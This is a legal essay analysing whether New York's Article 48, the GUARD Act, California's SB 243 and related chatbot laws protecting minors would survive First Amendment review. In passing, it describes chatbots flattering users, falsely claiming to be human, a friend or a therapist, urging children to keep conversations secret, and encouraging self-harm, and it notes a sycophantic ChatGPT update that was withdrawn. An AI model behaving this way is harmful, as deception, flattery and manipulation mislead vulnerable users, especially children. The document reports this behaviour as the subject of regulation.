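Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) that states have a strong constitutional basis for checking chatbot users' ages. He starts from the principle in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* that a state with the power to do something also has the ordinary means of doing it. States may protect children from unfair and deceptive business practices, so in his view they may check ages to do that.

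The argument works when a law targets a deceptive practice, such as a chatbot telling a 14-year-old that it is a real girl. It works less well for honest speech that legislators consider bad for children. If California had called violent video games an unfair product for child consumers, it would surely still have lost *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*.

Thayer also relies on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congress had worried about both what the app showed Americans and the data it collected. The Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law because of the data alone, so it did not matter whether the other concern was about content. A state could likewise defend limits on a chatbot's memory as data protection, but the only reason to ban flattery is what flattering words do to the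 person reading them. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and they stressed that their ruling was narrow.

One argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Chatbots also respond mainly to users, so their makers may have weaker speech rights. Even if they do, that wouldn't weaken users' own right to read.

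Thayer's most distinctive argument is that a chatbot is no more a public square than a child's diary is. The Supreme Court used that phrase for social media, where people debate politics and petition officials, in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), when it struck down a law keeping registered sex offenders off such sites. Thayer is right about the difference, but the First Amendment also protects what people read and write alone. Many children played the games in *Brown* by themselves, and courts would also strike down a ban on diaries.

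He also compares chatbots to swimming pools. Under the doctrine of attractive nuisance, a landowner who keeps something dangerous that tempts children must take precautions, such as building a fence. This is a good argument for negligence suits like those against OpenAI, but a weaker defense of an age-check law, because the law would make adults identify themselves before they read something and a pool fence doesn't.

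Thayer advises legislators to avoid content-based rules, since most chatbots do not mainly distribute obscenity. He would have every chatbot require an account, check ages when users open one, link children's accounts to their parents' and publish safety data. Such a law would probably face intermediate scrutiny, and he thinks it would pass. New York's law departs from this advice by regulating what chatbots may say, which makes it harder to defend.

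### The case against them

FIRE argues that assembling words to convey information is the essence of speech, whatever tool is used. It warns that if courts decided otherwise, the government could control what people learn and how they learn it. Bloomberg Government mentions a possible rule barring chatbots from recognizing more than two genders.

The industry group CCIA (2026) raised more practical objections in a letter asking Hochul to veto the bill. It predicted that the bill would effectively eliminate adaptive tutoring, creative writing tools and special education programs that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils. Minors might then turn to foreign or underground services.

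Supporters of the law can reply that an adult can get every feature back by passing a check, and that a minor keeps a chatbot that explains, translates and answers questions. CCIA also overstates the loss. The memory limit covers health and personal matters, not test answers, so a tutoring program could still adapt to a pupil's mistakes in fractions. But the objection has some force, because a program that remembered from last week that the pupil has dyslexia would break the rule.

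### Speech or design?

Article 48 calls the 12 things it restricts "design features". In the enacted text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), nine of the 12 entries begin by describing outputs the chatbot generates, and the definition of a tenth, deceiving minors, also refers to outputs. The attorney general would usually have to read the conversation to find a violation.

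States have not always won in court by arguing that a law regulates design features. Arkansas's Act 901 barred social media platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they know can have harmful effects. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a federal judge blocked the law because it prohibited too much protected speech.

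However, a rule is not content-based just because someone has to read the words to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court treated a billboard rule as content-neutral even though an inspector had to read each sign. New York's best argument is that flattery and opinion are not subjects or messages, since a chatbot can flatter a user about anything. This argument is stronger for some chatbot features than for others.

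The ban on personal opinions is the closest to a rule about the manner of speech, because a chatbot can still express every idea in another form. It may tell a teenager that many historians blame Germany for the First World War, as long as it doesn't present this as its own view. But that makes it hard to see what harm the ban prevents. The Business Council of New York State gives the example of a tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer".

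The rule on emotional questions is content-based on almost any reading, because it applies to one subject, the user's emotions. It could also do harm, since a chatbot may break the rule by asking a girl how she is feeling after she mentions that she hasn't slept for a week. Yet New York's earlier law on AI companions requires operators to look for signs of suicidal thinking.

The ban on flattery may be harder for New York to defend, because it restricts praise but not criticism. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court held that refusing to register disparaging trademarks was viewpoint discrimination, the type of content-based restriction that courts distrust most. New York could answer that flattery means insincere or excessive praise, but it would then have to prove in court that the user did not deserve the praise.

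A chatbot's claim to be a user's friend raises the question of when the law can restrict false speech. The Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), so speech does not lose protection just because it is false. States can punish lies that cheat customers, which probably includes a chatbot presenting itself as a licensed therapist. "I'm your friend" is harder to classify because it is barely a factual claim. A related rule bars chatbots from presenting themselves as fictional human characters, so a chatbot could not play Juliet for a 15-year-old rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet*.

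The limit on memory is the only one of the 12 that an official could clearly check without reading the replies, because the official could examine what information the software retrieves. It restricts what a company does with data, as privacy laws do. The best precedent against it is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records to market to doctors. But Vermont's law singled out marketing, while Article 48 bars a chatbot from using what users confided in the past for any purpose. Article 48 does single out health and personal matters, but so do many privacy laws.

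Some of the other bans restrict content but have better justifications. Few parents would defend a chatbot that told a child to keep their conversations secret. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which involved a man who urged people he met online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but kept the ban on assisting it. Article 48 covers outputs that promote suicide as well as those that facilitate it. The ban on facilitating suicide is therefore more likely to survive, although a court may allow broader restrictions where the listener is a child.

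The ban on sexually explicit material resembles the law upheld in *Ginsberg v. New York*, but its definition comes from the federal law on child pornography, which makes no exception for works of serious value. A chatbot that describes a scene from a literary novel to a 17-year-old might therefore break a rule that *Ginsberg* would not support.

### Strict scrutiny

New York's interest in protecting children is compelling, and even CCIA says it shares the goal, but the state will have difficulty proving harm. The Court in *Brown* required a direct causal link between violent video games and harm to minors, and Article 48 contains no legislative findings about harm. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths help the state defend the rules on self-harm and secrecy, but it has little evidence to support the rules on opinions and flattery beyond surveys showing that many teenagers confide in chatbots.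 Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the bill's sponsors wrote it with Attorney General Letitia James, so her office has had time to collect evidence.

Some judges would ask less of the state. The Sixth Circuit's ruling for Ohio rested partly on evidence of harm that Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, dismiss as cherry-picked horror stories. But courts more often start from Justice Scalia's statement in *Brown* that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". Judge Ozerden relied on it when he blocked Mississippi's social media law, according to MediaPost's *Mississippi Can't Enforce Social Media Law Against Meta, YouTube And Others*.

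The state would also have to show that gentler measures would not work as well. Challengers could propose several:

- parental controls, such as the time limits and site blocking that CCIA's members already offer
- disclosure, with no liability for a chatbot that clearly identifies itself as AI
- restrictions only for users the company knows to be minors
- a narrower law that covers companion services and leaves general assistants alone.

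New York would have particular trouble showing that disclosure rules are not enough. Its earlier law, which requires notices and crisis referrals, took effect in November 2025, and the Business Council complained that legislators were adding a much broader one before anyone could tell whether the first worked. The state could answer that a notice does not stop a lonely child from becoming attached to a chatbot and that many parents never turn on parental controls. Both points are plausible, but the government lost *Ashcroft v. ACLU* because it had not proved a similar claim about filters. ITIF would prefer parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

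Article 48 is also loosely tailored to its aim. It lets a customer service bot flatter a child, and it does not cover films or influencers that do the same. It gives parents no way to approve a feature, so a mother who wants her son to practice French with a fictional Parisian cannot allow it. It applies the same rules to 17-year-olds and 7-year-olds. CCIA would limit the law to children under 13, but that would leave out the teenagers whose deaths led to the best-known lawsuits.

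The bans on opinions, flattery and emotional questions would probably fail strict scrutiny. Among the bans on non-sexual speech, the rules on secrecy and on facilitating self-harm have the best chance of surviving, because the speech they cover is directly connected to serious harm and restricting it burdens users very little.

### Intermediate scrutiny

If a judge treated the law as content-neutral, New York would not have to choose the least restrictive means, and its earlier law on notices would matter much less. The state could also rely on reasonable predictions about harm, but it would still need an interest unrelated to suppressing speech. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a case about protest signs outside embassies, Justice O'Connor reasoned that a listener's reaction to words is not a mere side effect of speech. Challengers would say that a child's attachment to a chatbot is such a reaction,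 while the state would say that it is regulating dependence on a machine, whatever the conversation is about.

Some parts of New York's age check could help it survive in court. Users face the check only if they want one of the 12 features, they have more than one way to prove their age, and the operator must delete the information it collects. But New York sets no limit on how many adults the check may wrongly refuse, and the law covers almost every general assistant.

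The memory limit and the ban on pretending to be human would probably pass. The bans on opinions and flattery are doubtful because they would change a huge number of ordinary answers to prevent harm in relatively few conversations. That is hard to reconcile with a test that forbids burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

### Vagueness

A court can strike down a law that is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids. Judges apply this rule more strictly to laws that affect speech, because people who are unsure what is forbidden tend to avoid legal speech too. Two justices in *Brown*, Samuel Alito and John Roberts, would have struck down California's video game law for vagueness alone.

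Levy reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum considers several of New York's categories broadly worded or undefined. CCIA points out that the ban on encouraging a child to "self-isolate" could cover basic public health warnings. As written, it could apply to a chatbot that told a teenager with measles to stay home. The engagement rule forbids only outputs that override the chatbot's own safety guardrails, so it does little to restrict a chatbot with few guardrails.

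Not every complaint is persuasive. "Self-isolate" appears next to words about secrecy and avoiding professional help, so it most naturally means withdrawing from other people. The Business Council's fear that the rule on emotional questions would cover "How can I help you today?" is far-fetched. AI companies have some idea of what sycophancy is, since OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it was too flattering. The attorney general can issue regulations that define the terms, but until she does, companies rely on a narrow reading at their own risk.

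### Anonymity and adults who decline

The Supreme Court protected anonymous pamphlets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), partly because authors may fear retaliation or ostracism. Thayer thinks this concern barely applies to someone who is only talking to a chatbot. But the company that runs the chatbot may keep the conversation, and a court can order the company to hand over what it has.

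The Court has also protected readers and viewers who face no hostile audience, such as the addressees in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, who dealt only with the post office. In *Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium v. FCC* (1996), the Court struck down a rule that made cable subscribers ask in writing for certain sexual channels, partly because subscribers might fear for their reputations if the list of those who asked became public.

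Anonymity alone will probably not defeat Article 48, given how little weight the *Paxton* majority gave to privacy.

An adult who declines the check in effect gets the children's version, which will not give opinions, remember an illness the user mentioned yesterday or play a human character. This resembles the book law in *Butler v. Michigan*. New York would reply that, unlike Michigan, it lets adults have the full version if they take a check. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court accepted that burden, but only for material that minors had no right to see. A court would also need to know how many adults refuse the check over privacy fears, and there is little evidence on that for chatbots.

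### Excluding minors altogether

The GUARD Act would be harder to defend because it would bar a 17-year-old from companion chatbots even if both parents approved. Thayer relies on Justice Thomas's dissent in *Brown* about parents' authority. The dissent supports the parent-controlled accounts Thayer recommends, but it counts against a ban that overrides parents.

The phrase "friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication" describes the content of a conversation better than how a product works, though supporters could argue that the ban depends on what a product is designed to do, as Florida's social media law depends on features like infinite scrolling. Under strict scrutiny, challengers could point to Article 48 and Adam's Law as less restrictive alternatives, because both let minors keep using chatbots.

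The age check is another weakness because it covers every chatbot, not just companions. Thayer would answer that the check is content-neutral because it is universal. That may be right, but a state, or here Congress, still faces a tradeoff. A broader check has a better claim to the easier test but burdens more speech when a court applies that test.

The bill's criminal fines are more likely to survive in court, at least for chatbots that solicit minors for sexual conduct, because they require fault and do not depend on age checks.

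Congress could still act this year. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in mid-November that senators hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defense bill, which may not include the GUARD Act. Without waiting for a new statute, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would raise the same First Amendment questions as a law, and OpenAI could hardly obey it without checking every user's age.

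### Disclosure and safety duties

California's SB 243 is the safest of the three designs because it requires no age check and lets adults use everything. Its main risk is the rule against compelled speech, which generally stops the government from making people say things. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), however, a state can require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion, that other providers offered.

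By this standard, some of SB 243's notices are easier to defend than others. "You are talking to an AI" is a plain fact about the service, and a published protocol for handling suicidal users mostly describes the company's own practice. The reminder to take a break is advice, so it fits the exception less well, though it burdens the company little. The warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is the most vulnerable to challenge, because it makes a company express a negative opinion of its own product.

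Courts have already shown some hostility to mandatory health warnings. In November 2025, Judge William Martínez blocked a Colorado law that made social media companies tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). He found that the law probably failed strict scrutiny (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025).

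Courts will consider the point again in two newer suits. NetChoice sued on 13 November 2026 over S4505, a New York law that forces websites to display state-scripted warnings, according to *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026). *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) covers a similar challenge to California's AB 56. Thayer, who favors regulation, draws much the same line. He thinks a state can require statistics, such as how many minors a company detects, but that making a company call its own service harmful to minors may bring stricter review.

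SB 243's duty to keep sexually explicit images from known minors is close to the law upheld in *Ginsberg* and would probably stand, but Adam's Law is about to delete it. Adam's Law combines the two kinds of rule in New York's list. Its limits on session length, notifications and memory apply whatever the chatbot says, while its bans on 14 kinds of behavior, such as simulating romantic interest, raise the same objections as Article 48's bans on outputs. These bans are a little easier to defend than Article 48's because an operator only has to take reasonable measures to prevent the behavior.

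### If a court strikes down part of Article 48

*Moody* makes it difficult, but not impossible, to attack a whole law at once. DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) describes the Virginia ruling as building on *Moody*, yet the judge still blocked the time limit. Article 48 also contains a severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of the law in force if courts strike down one part. New York courts usually honor such clauses if legislators would have wanted the remainder to stand alone, a test that goes back to Judge Benjamin Cardozo in 1920. Judges would therefore probably consider the features separately.

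| Restricted feature | Best defense | Prospects if output is speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit material | *Ginsberg* | Good, if limited to material obscene for minors |
| Using old health and personal information | Privacy rule, unrelated to any message | Good |
| Claiming to be human; deceiving minors | Consumer deception | Good, except for fiction |
| Secrecy and isolation; self-harm and drug abuse | Direct link to serious harm | Fair |
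| Engagement ahead of guardrails | Regulates a company's priorities | Fair, but vague |
| Claimed relationships or authority | Deception, for false professional claims | Poor otherwise |
| Opinions, flattery, emotional questions | Prevents dependence | Poor |
| Features the attorney general adds | Depends on the regulation | Unknown |

The age check would survive only as a condition on offering the features the law still restricted, and companies can avoid it by removing those features for everyone. Few people would mind losing encouragement of self-harm or claims to be human, but adults want a chatbot that remembers them, and some want sexual role-play. If only the stronger provisions survived, New Yorkers would have to prove their age mainly to get memory and sexual role-play.

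A court could instead strike down the age check and keep the bans. Much like SB 243, the law would then forbid the features only for users the operator actually knows are minors. Adults could no longer object to showing identification, but the bans' limits on minors' rights would still have to satisfy *Brown*.

Even a successful lawsuit may protect only a few companies. MediaPost reports that the Mississippi order protected only eight, so a platform outside NetChoice, such as TikTok, would have had to raise its own defense. A small chatbot company might have to comply with Article 48 while its larger competitors did not.

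### If a chatbot's output is not speech

Under rational-basis review, nearly every feature in the table would survive, including the bans on flattery and opinions, and the GUARD Act's exclusion of minors probably would too. Challengers could still argue that a law is too vague, because the due process requirement of clarity applies to all laws, but judges apply it more leniently when no speech is at stake. Challengers could also point out that what users say to a chatbot is still speech, so requiring an age check first might call for stricter review.

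Whether a chatbot's replies count as speech would matter least for SB 243's notices, because the company's right not to display words the state requires does not depend on the answer.
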